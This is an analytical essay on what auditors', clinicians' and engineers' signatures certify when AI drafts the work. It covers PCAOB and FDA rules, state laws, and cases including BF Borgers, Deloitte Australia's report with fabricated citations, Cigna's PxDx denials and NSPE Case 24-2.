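Auditors often need help from people in other fields. For example, a company with a large pension scheme has to estimate what it will owe its retired workers decades from now, and few auditors could redo an actuary's model of how long those workers will live.

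AS 1210 covers specialists whom the audit firm hires from outside, and an appendix to the supervision standard sets similar requirements for those it employs. The auditor assesses the specialist's knowledge, skill and ability, and for an outsider also looks at ties to the company that could affect objectivity. The auditor and specialist agree on who is responsible for the data, the assumptions and the methods. The auditor then reads the specialist's report and evaluates whether its findings are consistent with the specialist's own work, the other evidence and what the auditor knows about the company. If the findings are inconsistent with any of these, or if the specialist had no reasonable basis for an important assumption, the auditor ordinarily has to do more work or ask the specialist to do it.

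If the actuary's model assumes an average employee age of 35 and the payroll records show 52, the auditor should notice and be able to say roughly which way the error moves the pension debt. The auditor does not have to be able to build the model. The equivalent international standard, ISA 620, requires the auditor to understand the expert's field well enough to set the expert's task and evaluate whether the result is adequate for the audit.

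This is a reasonable answer to the problem Hardwig raised about relying on experts. The auditor relies on someone else for the evidence but understands enough to ask the right question and recognise some wrong answers. Part of the procedure for using a specialist also works for an AI system, since anyone can compare a model's output with the payroll.

The PCAOB's rule on specialists does not fit most audit uses of AI. The PCAOB defines a specialist as a person with special skill or knowledge in a field other than accounting or auditing, and most of what audit firms want from AI is accounting and auditing. A manager also cannot judge the tool as they would a colleague after a year of working together, because a good record on ordinary leases is little evidence of how the tool will handle an unusual one.

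The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, which writes the international ethics code for accountants, issued the code's technology provisions in 2023, and they took effect in December 2024. Many countries base their rules on this code, although the PCAOB has its own. Under the code, an accountant who intends to use a technology's output must determine whether that use is appropriate for the purpose. The factors to consider include whether anyone has tested the tool for that purpose, whether the inputs are suitable, and how much the accountant will rely on the output. Another is whether the accountant can understand, use and explain the technology, or has access to an expert who can.

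That alternative is sensible, since few accountants could explain how a language model works, but it lets an accountant satisfy the provision without personally understanding the tool. The provision also mostly concerns knowledge of the tool, which cannot replace an understanding of the content. The code's warning about automation bias is more useful to a tired manager reviewing the fortieth workpaper of the day.

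### BF Borgers: three approvals within seconds

On 3 May 2024 the SEC (2024) charged BF Borgers, an audit firm in Colorado, and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with a fraud that affected more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. In that period, 369 clients used the firm's work in their filings, and at least 75% of those filings included audits or reviews that did not meet PCAOB standards. In more than 500 filings, the firm's audit report falsely stated that it had followed those standards.

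At Borgers's direction, staff copied the workpapers from a client's previous audit or review, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The files regularly recorded planning meetings that had never happened. The firm's software let each person sign off on a workpaper electronically. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers* reports that Borgers gave one employee several usernames, which the employee used to sign as the staff auditor, the engagement partner and the quality reviewer within seconds. At least 1,625 filings and disclosures went out without the required quality review, including 336 annual and 1,039 quarterly reports.

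The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million. Both accepted permanent suspensions from practising as accountants before the SEC, without admitting or denying its findings.

Anyone who checked only for approvals would have found a complete set, from three apparently different people in the right roles. If the copied workpapers once described real work, they may even have been clear enough for an outside auditor to follow. The evidence against them was that the approvals were seconds apart and the files matched the previous ones except for the dates.

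The workload was another clue. Hamilton & Associates quote a PCAOB inspection report which found that one partner was responsible for 147 public-company audits in a year and one quality reviewer for 103. With about 250 working days in a year, the partner had less than two days for each audit, even without holidays or other duties. When the PCAOB's inspectors examined the work in 2022, they found deficiencies in all 11 audits they reviewed.

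This was deliberate fraud and apparently involved no AI, so it is a poor guide to how often honest auditors approve work they have not reviewed. But honest people could leave a very similar record. If a junior approves an AI-drafted workpaper because the manager will look at it, the manager approves it because the junior already has, and the partner sees two approvals and adds a third, the file will show three reviews even though nobody reviewed the workpaper. The recorded times would be more plausible, so this would be harder to detect.

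### What regulators have issued on AI

The PCAOB has no auditing standard specifically on AI. It amended two standards in 2024 to cover technology-assisted analysis, such as software that tests every transaction in a ledger, but the Federal Register (2024) notice says the changes do not address specific matters relating to AI. The changes also do not cover how a firm decides whether a tool is suitable. The PCAOB's staff published an update that year on how firms were using generative AI, but it set no requirements.

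The idea of a "human-in-the-lead" comes from a speech that George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, gave on 5 November 2025. In the text published by the PCAOB as *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, Botic said there were questions about how to keep a human in the loop or, "possibly more appropriately, a human-in-the-lead". The law firm King & Spalding's summary, *PCAOB SEIAG Meeting Highlights* (2025), turned this into an emphasis on maintaining a human-in-the-lead model, which is firmer than what Botic said. Botic was speaking personally and did not define the term. A natural reading is that the auditor decides what to test and what evidence would be convincing before seeing the tool's answer, whereas a human in the loop might only approve the answer.

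Botic also warned that AI could erode auditors' critical thinking and professional scepticism. The speech supported this with research on university students, who put in less mental effort with language models than with ordinary search but reasoned less well. That makes the worry plausible, but the finding may not apply to auditors, who, unlike students writing assignments, could lose their licences.

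At the same meeting, another board member, Christina Ho, was more worried about the lack of guidance. In the PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025), Ho argued that unclear rules could push firms back to less effective manual methods, and asked for guidance on validating AI models, documenting their use and controlling quality. In November 2026, the PCAOB's online agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, listed AI guidance as something the staff was still planning. The guidance is to cover both companies' use of AI in financial reporting and auditors' own use. The agenda calls AI "super intelligence", the federal government's current term. A broader project on data and technology is still at the research stage. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB to Seek Public Input on Standard-Setting Agenda for First Time* describes it as an old project without a rigid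 timeline.

Hood (2026), in *PCAOB's Logothetis*, reports that PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis thinks AI will strengthen accounting but can do only part of an auditor's job. The American Institute of CPAs, the main US accountants' body, has published a practice aid for auditors that covers the same two subjects as the PCAOB's planned guidance, according to Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA Practice Aid Provides Guidance to Auditors on AI Use*.

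The nearest binding change is QC 1000, the PCAOB's new standard on how a firm controls quality across its audits. It requires firms to identify risks and design policies to guard against them, which should include the risk that staff approve AI output without reviewing it properly. The PCAOB adopted the standard in 2024. Deloitte's *PCAOB Postpones Effective Date of Quality Control Standard* (2025) explains that the PCAOB then delayed it by a year, to 15 December 2026, because some firms were struggling to implement it.

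Amendments that the PCAOB (2026) adopted in September and the SEC approved on 2 November will make the quality-control standard somewhat less demanding. One drops a requirement for an external check on the quality-control system. Another requires a firm that finds a flawed audit to look for similar flaws in its other audits only if the flaw left, or could have left, the conclusion wrong or without enough evidence. This is a sensible way to save money when one careless manager caused the flaw. But a faulty AI tool may repeat the same mistake in every audit that uses it, so a firm would be wise to search more widely than the rule requires.

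Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, issued guidance on AI in audit in June 2025. The guidance works through an example of an AI tool and explains what auditors should document, but adds no new requirements. The regulator also reviewed how the six largest firms approve automated tools. It found that they tracked how much staff used the tools but did not formally monitor the effect on audit quality.

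### The Deloitte Australia report

A well-documented failure at a large accounting firm came from its consulting work. Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025. The work was an assurance review, not an audit of accounts, so the PCAOB's rules did not apply, but readers relied on the firm's name much as they would for an audit.

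Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney who works on health and welfare law, found about 20 errors in Deloitte's report. The report cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. One of the non-existent works was a book attributed to a law professor at Rudge's university. Rudge had never heard of the book, and its title was well outside the professor's field. Neither Deloitte's reviewers nor the department had caught the errors before publication.

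Deloitte acknowledged that some footnotes and references were wrong. A corrected version appeared in October, with 127 references instead of 141 and a disclosure that the team had used a tool built on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The firm repaid the last instalment of its fee, roughly A$98,000. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

That may be true, since a sound recommendation can have a false footnote. But a reader who found that a tenth of the sources had disappeared would reasonably wonder what else nobody had checked. Rudge knew the field well enough to suspect the book at once, but the reviewers could have caught it without that knowledge by looking up all 141 references, which would have taken about seven hours at three minutes each.

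## What a clinician's signature asserts

Doctors have no standard certificate like the one company officers sign. A hospital doctor may sign dozens of documents a day, and the rules for those signatures come from hospital standards, payment rules, insurance law and the courts.

Suppose a trainee examines a man who has had a cough for two months. An AI system drafts the note, and a senior doctor signs it. A radiologist then signs the report on his chest scan. If his insurer refuses to pay for a further test, a doctor who works for the insurer and has never met him signs the refusal. Each signature is supposed to show that a doctor exercised judgment, but the rules meant to ensure this differ a great deal.

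### The note

US federal rules for hospitals require each entry in a patient's record to be complete, dated, timed and authenticated by the person responsible for the service. Authentication identifies who is responsible for the entry but doesn't show how that person checked it. This mattered less when doctors wrote their own notes, because a doctor who wrote "no blood in the sputum" had normally asked the patient about it.

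Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. A scribe's note can imply that a question was asked when nobody asked it. The doctor has one advantage over an engineer checking a drainage calculation, because the doctor was in the room. That advantage fades if the doctor signs twenty notes together at the end of the day.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, is one of the first laws to address this directly. It lets practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on treatment, if they stay within the scope of their licence, break no other law and review all records created with AI. They must also tell patients that they are using it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and up to $25,000 for a knowing one, and three or more violations can lead to disciplinary action against the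 practitioner's licence.

*S.B. No. 1188*, as introduced by its sponsor, Kolkhorst, contained a stronger duty to review than the final law. It would have required practitioners to review AI information "to ensure the accuracy of the information for that patient" before entering it in the record. A Texas Legislature amendment replaced this with a review consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. The law therefore does not specify the review's purpose or require it to happen before the information is entered.

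The Texas Medical Board's *Medical Records* rule, as it stood in March 2025, requires a complete, contemporaneous and legible account of each encounter, and lists what the account must contain, such as the history, the diagnosis and the plan. It doesn't mention AI or explain how to review a draft. Its closest provision requires any pre-populated fields in the examination findings to contain current and accurate information. A doctor could reasonably read that as covering AI text, but the board wrote it with templates in mind.

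The Texas law also requires review only when AI is used for diagnosis, so a scribe that only writes up the conversation may fall outside it. Doctors would be unwise to rely on that. The Texas Medical Liability Trust, which insures doctors, summarises the law in *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*. The summary includes sample wording under which the provider reviews a scribe's note before it enters the chart, a timing requirement that the legislature dropped.

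Professional guidance is mostly less specific. *Helping Medicine Evolve* (Pierce, 2026) describes the Texas Medical Association's policy as treating AI as a tool, with physicians in the lead. The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, reporting of safety events, bias and staff training. These measures are sensible but voluntary, and a hospital could have all of them while its doctors signed notes without reading them. Experiments can measure how many errors doctors catch when they do read the drafts.

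### The trainee's work

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, has a much more demanding rule for senior doctors who supervise residents (doctors in specialist training). Under the eCFR's *Services Furnished by Physicians in Providers, Supervising Physicians in Teaching Settings*, Medicare pays the senior doctor's fee for a service involving a resident only if the senior doctor was present during its "key portion", so reading the resident's note afterwards is not enough.

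The rule adapts presence to the work:

- In surgery, the senior doctor must be there for all critical portions and immediately available for the rest, but can miss the opening and closing of the wound.
- In a procedure done through an endoscope, the senior doctor must be there for the entire viewing.
- In an ordinary consultation, the senior doctor must be there in person for the part that determines how much the visit costs. Training sites outside metropolitan areas may use live video.

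The record must also show that the senior doctor was present. For years Medicare's claims manual listed "seen and agree" as an insufficient note because it didn't show what the doctor had done. The rules now let the senior doctor sign and date an account written by someone else.

Being present gives the signer evidence that may be missing from the note. A senior doctor who listens to the man's chest can hear a wheeze that the resident missed, which even a careful reading of the note would not reveal. However, a doctor can be present without paying attention, and the rule lets the doctor it is meant to constrain choose when to be there. Palmetto GBA's *Teaching Physicians*, guidance from a company that processes Medicare claims, defines the key portion as whatever part the teaching physician determines it to be. The word "significant" leaves a similar gap in the audit partner's duties.

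An exception for some outpatient clinics comes closer to testing understanding. For simpler visits, a resident with more than six months' training may see the patient alone. The senior doctor must then review the history, examination, diagnosis and tests with the resident during the visit or immediately after it. The senior doctor may direct no more than four residents at once and can have no other responsibilities. This discussion takes the place of the senior doctor's presence and is a natural time to ask questions such as "why do you think it's asthma?" The workload limits leave time for these questions.

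These are conditions for payment, and a doctor who breaks them has not necessarily treated anyone badly. They also apply only to residents. If an AI system takes the man's history, this rule does not require the doctor to repeat any of it, and it does not limit how many AI consultations one doctor may oversee.

### The imaging report

Requiring the radiologist to be present for the man's chest scan would make little sense, because the evidence is the image, which they can view at any time. The eCFR rules therefore allow payment when a physician other than a resident has "performed or reviewed" the interpretation, and require a written report for the hospital record.

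Medicare's claims manual requires the senior radiologist to indicate that they personally reviewed both the image and the resident's interpretation, and Medicare does not pay for a countersignature alone. A report that says "no nodule in the left lung" can be clear and consistent but still wrong, and the radiologist can check it only by looking at the scan.

AI can now help with either half of this work. Some software marks suspicious areas on the scan, and other software turns the radiologist's dictated findings into a finished report. With the second kind, the radiologist still reads the scan and can compare the draft with what he or she saw. If software both reads the scan and writes the report, a radiologist who checks only the text has reviewed no evidence. Federal rules limit how many cervical smear slides a laboratory worker may read in a day, but the payment rule for scans has no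 such limit.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the same distinction. It regulates software that analyses a medical image as a device. It doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that only summarises a radiologist's own findings and suggests a diagnosis from clinical guidelines, as long as a clinician is to review, revise and finalise the text and the tool meets the agency's other conditions.

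### "Independently review the basis"

The wider test behind that line, from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, is the closest US medical law comes to requiring that a clinician be able to understand an output. Decision-support software is not regulated as a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support or give recommendations to a health professional. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

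The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) illustrates this with two examples. One tool ranks chemotherapy drugs for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies. It identifies the full study reports, summarises how strong each study is, and points out which ones most closely match the patient. The FDA does not treat it as a device. The other tool ranks treatments for depression in much the same way, but doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest matches. The FDA treats it as a device because the doctor can't find out what the ranking is based on.

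The FDA recommends that software provide its purpose and inputs, a plain-language description of how its developers built and tested it, and what is known and missing for the particular patient. A doctor with this information could probably answer some of Woodward's what-if questions, such as whether the ranking would change if the patient had kidney disease.

The FDA's criterion applies to what the software is intended to do, not how the doctor uses it. Even if a tool presents every study, the doctor can click "accept" without opening one. The FDA's examples assume that the intended user has enough time and training to assess the studies, but a doctor with fifteen minutes for each patient may not have that time.

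The agency first set out its current approach in 2022, and it read the statute strictly. The third criterion refers to "recommendations" in the plural, and the agency took it to require that software offer a list of options and to exclude tools for time-critical decisions. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics objected that neither condition was in the statute, and that developers had to list several options even when only one was clinically appropriate.

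The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a further version on 29 January. The main changes are smaller than the announcement suggested:

- The FDA will not enforce the device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. It doesn't explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate.
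- The discussion of time-critical decisions has moved to the fourth criterion. The agency's reason is that a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation.
- The guidance puts more weight on usability. Software should show the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the reader.

The FDA seems right that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user cannot adequately consider other information. It therefore regulates software that predicts an event within the next 24 hours, but can exempt software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble. But the agency has not defined "time-critical", and the National Law Review points out that the term could cover many health care settings. A doctor in an overbooked clinic may have less time to consider a routine recommendation than the FDA assumes, even though the patient's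 case isn't urgent.

Opaque models raise another problem for the test. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The developer tells doctors the tool's purpose and summarises its performance, but does not adequately disclose which information the tool takes from the record, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables drove a given recommendation. The FDA concludes that doctors can't independently review the basis for the tool's recommendations, so the tool is a device.

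The last of these would be difficult for many modern models, because their developers can't fully say which variables mattered. A language model can readily generate reasons in plain English, but they may not be what produced the recommendation. A doctor can still check whether the reasons are medically sound, and that may even be the more important check, but the statute appears to require the basis of the recommendation itself. Covington found that the guidance didn't explain how AI products could meet the criteria, and the later version mentions AI techniques only in passing, as something a developer might describe.

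A tool that fails the test can still be sold, but it falls under the FDA's device rules, which for many products means that the agency reviews the evidence before sale. Doctors may therefore get the least explanation from tools that the FDA has examined. This trade is defensible and resembles the engineer's reliance on a rainfall table, but the agency has examined the tool in general, not its recommendation for the man with the cough.

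### Cigna: 1.2 seconds for each refusal

When an insurer refuses to pay because a treatment was not medically necessary, many US states require a doctor to make or review the decision. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, had used a system called PxDx to refuse more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022. The doctors had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request. That comes to about 100 hours in total, compared with 10,000 hours if they had spent two minutes on each.

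PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is much simpler than a language model. Cigna kept a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses, and software flagged any claim that did not match. According to former employees, the company's doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". According to company records, one medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months.

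In one of those refusals, Cigna would not pay for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that the test had been justified. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal.

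Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed the list, defended the policy as a cheap way to identify claims the company had a right to refuse.

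Muney's defence has some merit. If a test is never appropriate for a diagnosis, reading the file will not change the answer, and a doctor could approve the rule once and let software apply it. But then the honest thing would be for the doctor to sign the rule. A doctor's name on each letter implies that someone considered that patient's case. This mattered for Van Terheyden's claim, because the reason for the test was in a file that nobody had opened.

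Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue. Cigna had submitted a sworn statement that PxDx had not handled the insurance claims of three of the six patients. The patients offered no evidence against it, so the court held that those three could not sue over the use of PxDx. It also dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits, though Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that they could amend them. The other three patients' claims for breach of duty and unfair competition survived. As Courthouse News notes, a ruling at this stage does not decide who is right.

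In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, shows that the two sides were still gathering evidence and that the court had not yet considered whether the case could proceed as a class action. So the court has not yet ruled on whether signing a batch of refusals counts as a doctor's decision.

### What the newer laws require of the insurer's doctor

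California already required a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues, to make these refusals. The patients suing Cigna rely on that rule. It specifies who must decide but gives little detail about what they must do, so someone could argue that a competent doctor who clicked "submit" had decided.

Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025 after the Cigna reports and similar ones about other insurers, leaves less room for that. Software may not itself deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make the decision by reviewing and considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so it would not matter whether PxDx is an algorithm.

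A doctor who never opens the file can't truthfully claim to have done this, but one who opens it for five seconds might, because the law sets no minimum time and doesn't require the doctor to explain the decision to anyone in person. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan.

Other states followed in 2025. The AMA, the largest US doctors' association, lists new laws on insurers' use of AI in Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas. Arizona's requires the insurer's medical director to review a refusal individually and exercise independent medical judgment, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. Nebraska's prohibits insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a refusal. Nebraska's rule is easier to satisfy, since a signature added at the end might count as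 a second basis.

Texas's *S.B. No. 1411*, as introduced in 2025, had perhaps the most practical wording. It would have required a specialist to "open and document" a review of the patient's records before a refusal. An inspector can check a computer log to see whether a file was opened, which is much easier than checking whether someone exercised independent judgment. Under that rule, each of 300,000 unopened files would have been a violation, without any need for argument. The requirement is modest, and opening a file doesn't prove that the specialist understood it.

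### Accepting or overriding the AI

If the radiologist misses a tumour in the man's lung, the man can sue for malpractice. He would normally have to show that the radiologist did not act as a reasonably competent radiologist would have in the circumstances, and that this harmed him. Signing a report without reading it is not malpractice if the report happens to be right. In this respect the radiologist is like an officer who certifies accurate accounts without understanding them.

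The test is the same when an AI gives advice. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that doctors who follow the usual standard of care are generally safe from liability, even when an AI recommended something else that would have worked better. A doctor who harms a patient by departing from standard care on an AI's advice risks liability. The law as they described it encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway. This may change as AI improves, because at some point a competent doctor may be expected to use it.

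Jurors seem to give some independent weight to an AI's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave about 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor chose a drug dose and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than doctors who rejected it. Rejecting advice to use an unusual dose gave doctors no similar protection.

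In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues had participants read a story about a radiologist whom a patient had sued for missing a brain bleed. With no AI in the story, 56% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, 73% did. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, which was not reliably different from the result with no AI. A story about a missed lung cancer produced a similar pattern.

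These participants read short stories on their own. Real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other, so the percentages are unlikely to carry over to a courtroom. The direction of the effect is plausible, though, and it gives radiologists a reason to go along with a flag they think is wrong. An unnecessary follow-up scan rarely leads to a lawsuit, but overriding a flag that turns out to be right looks terrible in hindsight. If many radiologists defer to the AI for this reason, their signatures will add less to its output than patients suppose.

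The same study suggests a partial remedy. In the brain bleed story, participants were considerably less harsh when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms. Without that information, they may have assumed that a competent radiologist would hardly ever disagree with the AI. A radiologist can also help by writing down the reason for an override, for example that the flagged spot is an old scar that looked the same on a scan two years earlier. A jury can follow that explanation, and the radiologist could not honestly have written it without looking at both scans.

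## What an engineer's seal asserts

When US engineers approve drawings or calculations that affect public safety, they sign them and add a seal, a stamp with their name and licence number. According to the National Society of Professional Engineers' guide *What a PE Says with their Signature and Stamp* (2023), an engineer makes two statements by sealing work. The first is that the work is competent and meets accepted standards, which is similar to what officers, auditors and clinicians state when they sign. The second is that an engineer in "responsible charge" prepared the work or directed its preparation, which covers the engineer's role before signing. Medicare similarly requires senior doctors to be present for residents' work, but only as a condition for payment. The second statement makes the seal, at least on paper, the most demanding of the four signatures.

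### Control while the work is under way

Each state licenses its own engineers, and many of the states' rules resemble a model law from the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), the national body of state licensing boards. The model law defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision of engineering work". The Alabama Administrative Code adds legal responsibility for the work, and Section 6703 of the California Business and Professions Code refers instead to "independent control and direction". These phrases establish who must be in control but give little idea of what that person has to do.

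NSPE's Position Statement 10-1778, *Responsible Charge*, is more explicit. It describes an engineer who is "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". The engineer makes the engineering decisions personally, or directs and controls the people who make them. Reviewing documents "after preparation without involvement in the design and development process" does not count as responsible charge.

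The drainage example shows why. By the time a finished calculation reaches the engineer, someone has already chosen the Rational Method, drawn the boundary of the drainage area and decided how severe a storm to plan for. A reviewer at that stage sees those choices but not the alternatives nobody considered. An engineer who had helped choose the method would probably have asked about ponds before anyone calculated a flow.

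An AI system can draft the whole calculation in about a minute, which leaves almost no development process to be involved in. The engineer can still be involved before the draft, by choosing the method and telling the system about the pond, or afterwards, by asking for alternatives and changing the assumptions. But an engineer who types "size a drain for this site" and checks the answer, however carefully, closely resembles the late reviewer whom the position statement excludes.

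The statement is a professional society's view, and state rules can be more flexible. Under the Florida Administrative Code's *Definitions*, an engineer may either make a safety-related decision personally or review and approve a proposed decision before anyone implements it, and must consider alternatives either way. An AI draft could reasonably count as a set of proposed decisions. But the rule also makes the engineer responsible for the choice of design methods, so an engineer who never considered whether the Rational Method suited the site has not met it.

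### Being able to answer questions

Florida's rule also contains a test of whether an engineer was in responsible charge. The engineer must be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions "in sufficient detail as to leave little doubt" about his or her proficiency and involvement. The questions could concern the design criteria, the applicable codes, the method of analysis, the choice of materials or the economics of alternative solutions. The engineer must show that he or she made the decisions and knew enough to make them, but doesn't have to defend them as if under cross-examination.

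Of the rules that apply to these four professions, Florida's is probably the closest to a legal test of understanding. It requires the signer to be able to explain the work, whereas the audit documentation standard requires a file that a stranger could understand. An engineer who can discuss the method and the alternatives can explain why the work is as it is, and probably some of what would change if the facts changed. The rule does not specifically require the engineer to explain where the design could fail, though a question about the method could easily lead there.

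North Carolina introduced a similar test in May 2024. Tripp (2024), in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*, explains that an engineer must have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, and must:

- have and use the authority to change, reject or approve the work, both in progress and when finished;
- know its scope, needs, limitations and special requirements personally;
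- be capable of answering questions about the engineering decisions, in enough detail to demonstrate that knowledge;
- accept full responsibility for it.

The engineer bears the burden of proof and must keep records that demonstrate responsible charge. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, by contrast, a prosecutor has to prove what the officer knew.

North Carolina's previous rule let engineers take responsible charge only of work by their own employees. The board removed the word "employee" so that engineers could also supervise subcontractors, but it described in more detail what supervision involves. Tripp also reprints a ten-question test by Stacey Smith, a former board member. Some of its questions suit AI work well, such as whether the engineer set the criteria and spent enough time during the work to understand the details. The questions about whether the engineer trained the people doing the work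 and knows their methods and capabilities do not suit it well, because a software supplier can replace a model overnight.

Boards learn about engineers' work mostly from complaints, so few engineers have to pass such a test. Florida's board renewed 41,603 licences in the year to June 2025. It processed 192 complaints about engineering practice, issued 17 final orders and revoked no licences, according to Raybon (2025), in *Regulation in the AI Era*. Someone could ask the same questions before an engineer seals the work, but the rules do not require it.

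### Reproducing the output without AI

North Carolina's licensing board went further in July 2025, when its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) required an engineer who uses AI to "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". The engineer must also use only data that a licensee has verified, and keep records of the inputs, the outputs and how he or she validated them. *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026), a presentation by the board's assistant executive director, shortens the first requirement to "Work must be reproducible without AI".

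The guidelines require the engineer to be able to reproduce the output, but not to do so every time. This is easy for the drain, because anyone who knows the Rational Method can multiply 0.40 by 4 by 40. The requirement's meaning is less clear for work that no person could do by hand.

Engineers already seal a lot of work like that. In finite-element analysis, a program divides a structure such as a bridge into thousands of small pieces and solves the equations for all of them at once, which nobody could do by hand. The guidelines do not forbid this, since they exclude AI programs, not computers in general. If an AI system sets up and runs an analysis of a bridge, an engineer can meet the guidelines' demand by building the model in an ordinary finite-element program and reproducing the result.

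When engineers cannot repeat a finite-element analysis by hand, they still know which equations the program solves and can check its results. They can confirm that the forces at the supports add up to the load on the bridge, compare the result for one beam with a textbook formula, or divide the structure into smaller elements and see whether the answer changes. Together, these checks give an engineer who understands the method good reason to trust the result.

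A similar approach would work for an AI system that searches a million possible roof trusses and proposes the lightest. An engineer could not repeat the search by hand, but could analyse the proposed truss with ordinary software and show that it will hold up the roof. The engineer could not vouch for it being the lightest, but the building's occupants do not need to know that.

The demand becomes an obstacle when only AI can produce the answer. Suppose a model trained on thousands of past floods predicts peak flows more accurately than any standard formula. An engineer could test it against measured floods, but could not reach the same figure for a new site without it. Read literally, the guidelines would bar the engineer from relying on that figure and leave only a less accurate formula, which could make the public less safe. The demand is probably workable if "reproducing the output" means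 reaching the same safety conclusion by an independent method. Where no such method exists, boards will need a different rule, perhaps one that treats a well-tested model like a rainfall table.

### Case 24-2: one engineer, two reviews

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applies the society's code of ethics to cases involving unnamed engineers. Its main opinion on AI is Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. In it, Engineer A is an experienced environmental engineer who is less confident as a writer and has just lost the help of a retired mentor. A client wants both a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans to modify the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. Engineer A uses AI to draft both but reviews them very differently.

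| | The report | The plans |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer A's review | Checked key facts against journal articles, searched for copied wording and edited the text | Looked over the plans briefly and adjusted some elements to suit the site |
| What the client found | Satisfactory, though it read as if two people had written it | Misaligned dimensions, and missing safety features that local regulations required |
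| The board's view of the review | Thorough enough to keep the report under Engineer A's direction and control | Inadequate, so Engineer A did not maintain responsible charge |

The board nevertheless held that using AI for the report was only partly ethical, because Engineer A had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out necessary technical citations. It compared the upload to putting the information in the public domain, partly because the software was open-source. That reason is weak, because an engineer can run open-source software on an office computer without sharing the client's information with anyone. The concern makes more sense for a public online service.

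The board held that using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself, but that Engineer A acted unethically by sealing and delivering the output without maintaining responsible charge over it.

Two earlier cases support this approach. In Case 90-6, about 35 years ago, the board allowed engineers to seal documents made with computer-aided drafting and design systems, whether they had prepared the documents themselves or directed others who did. The board worried that engineers would use the software as a "crutch or substitute for judgement", and it expected AI to come next. In Case 98-3, an advertisement for a CD-ROM promised to make designing a highway as easy as clicking a mouse, even for someone who had never designed one. The board held that an engineer with no relevant experience could not ethically buy the disc and start offering design services. Engineer A is in a better position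 than that buyer because he or she was competent to do the work and could have found the errors.

The opinion is harder to reconcile with the society's own rule against review after the fact. The board quotes that rule against Engineer A's plans, but to explain why the report remained under Engineer A's direction and control, it cites the thorough review, fact-checking and edits, all of which came after the AI had produced its draft. Engineer A's earlier involvement was also much the same for both documents, since each time Engineer A gave the client's information to a tool and let it generate a draft.

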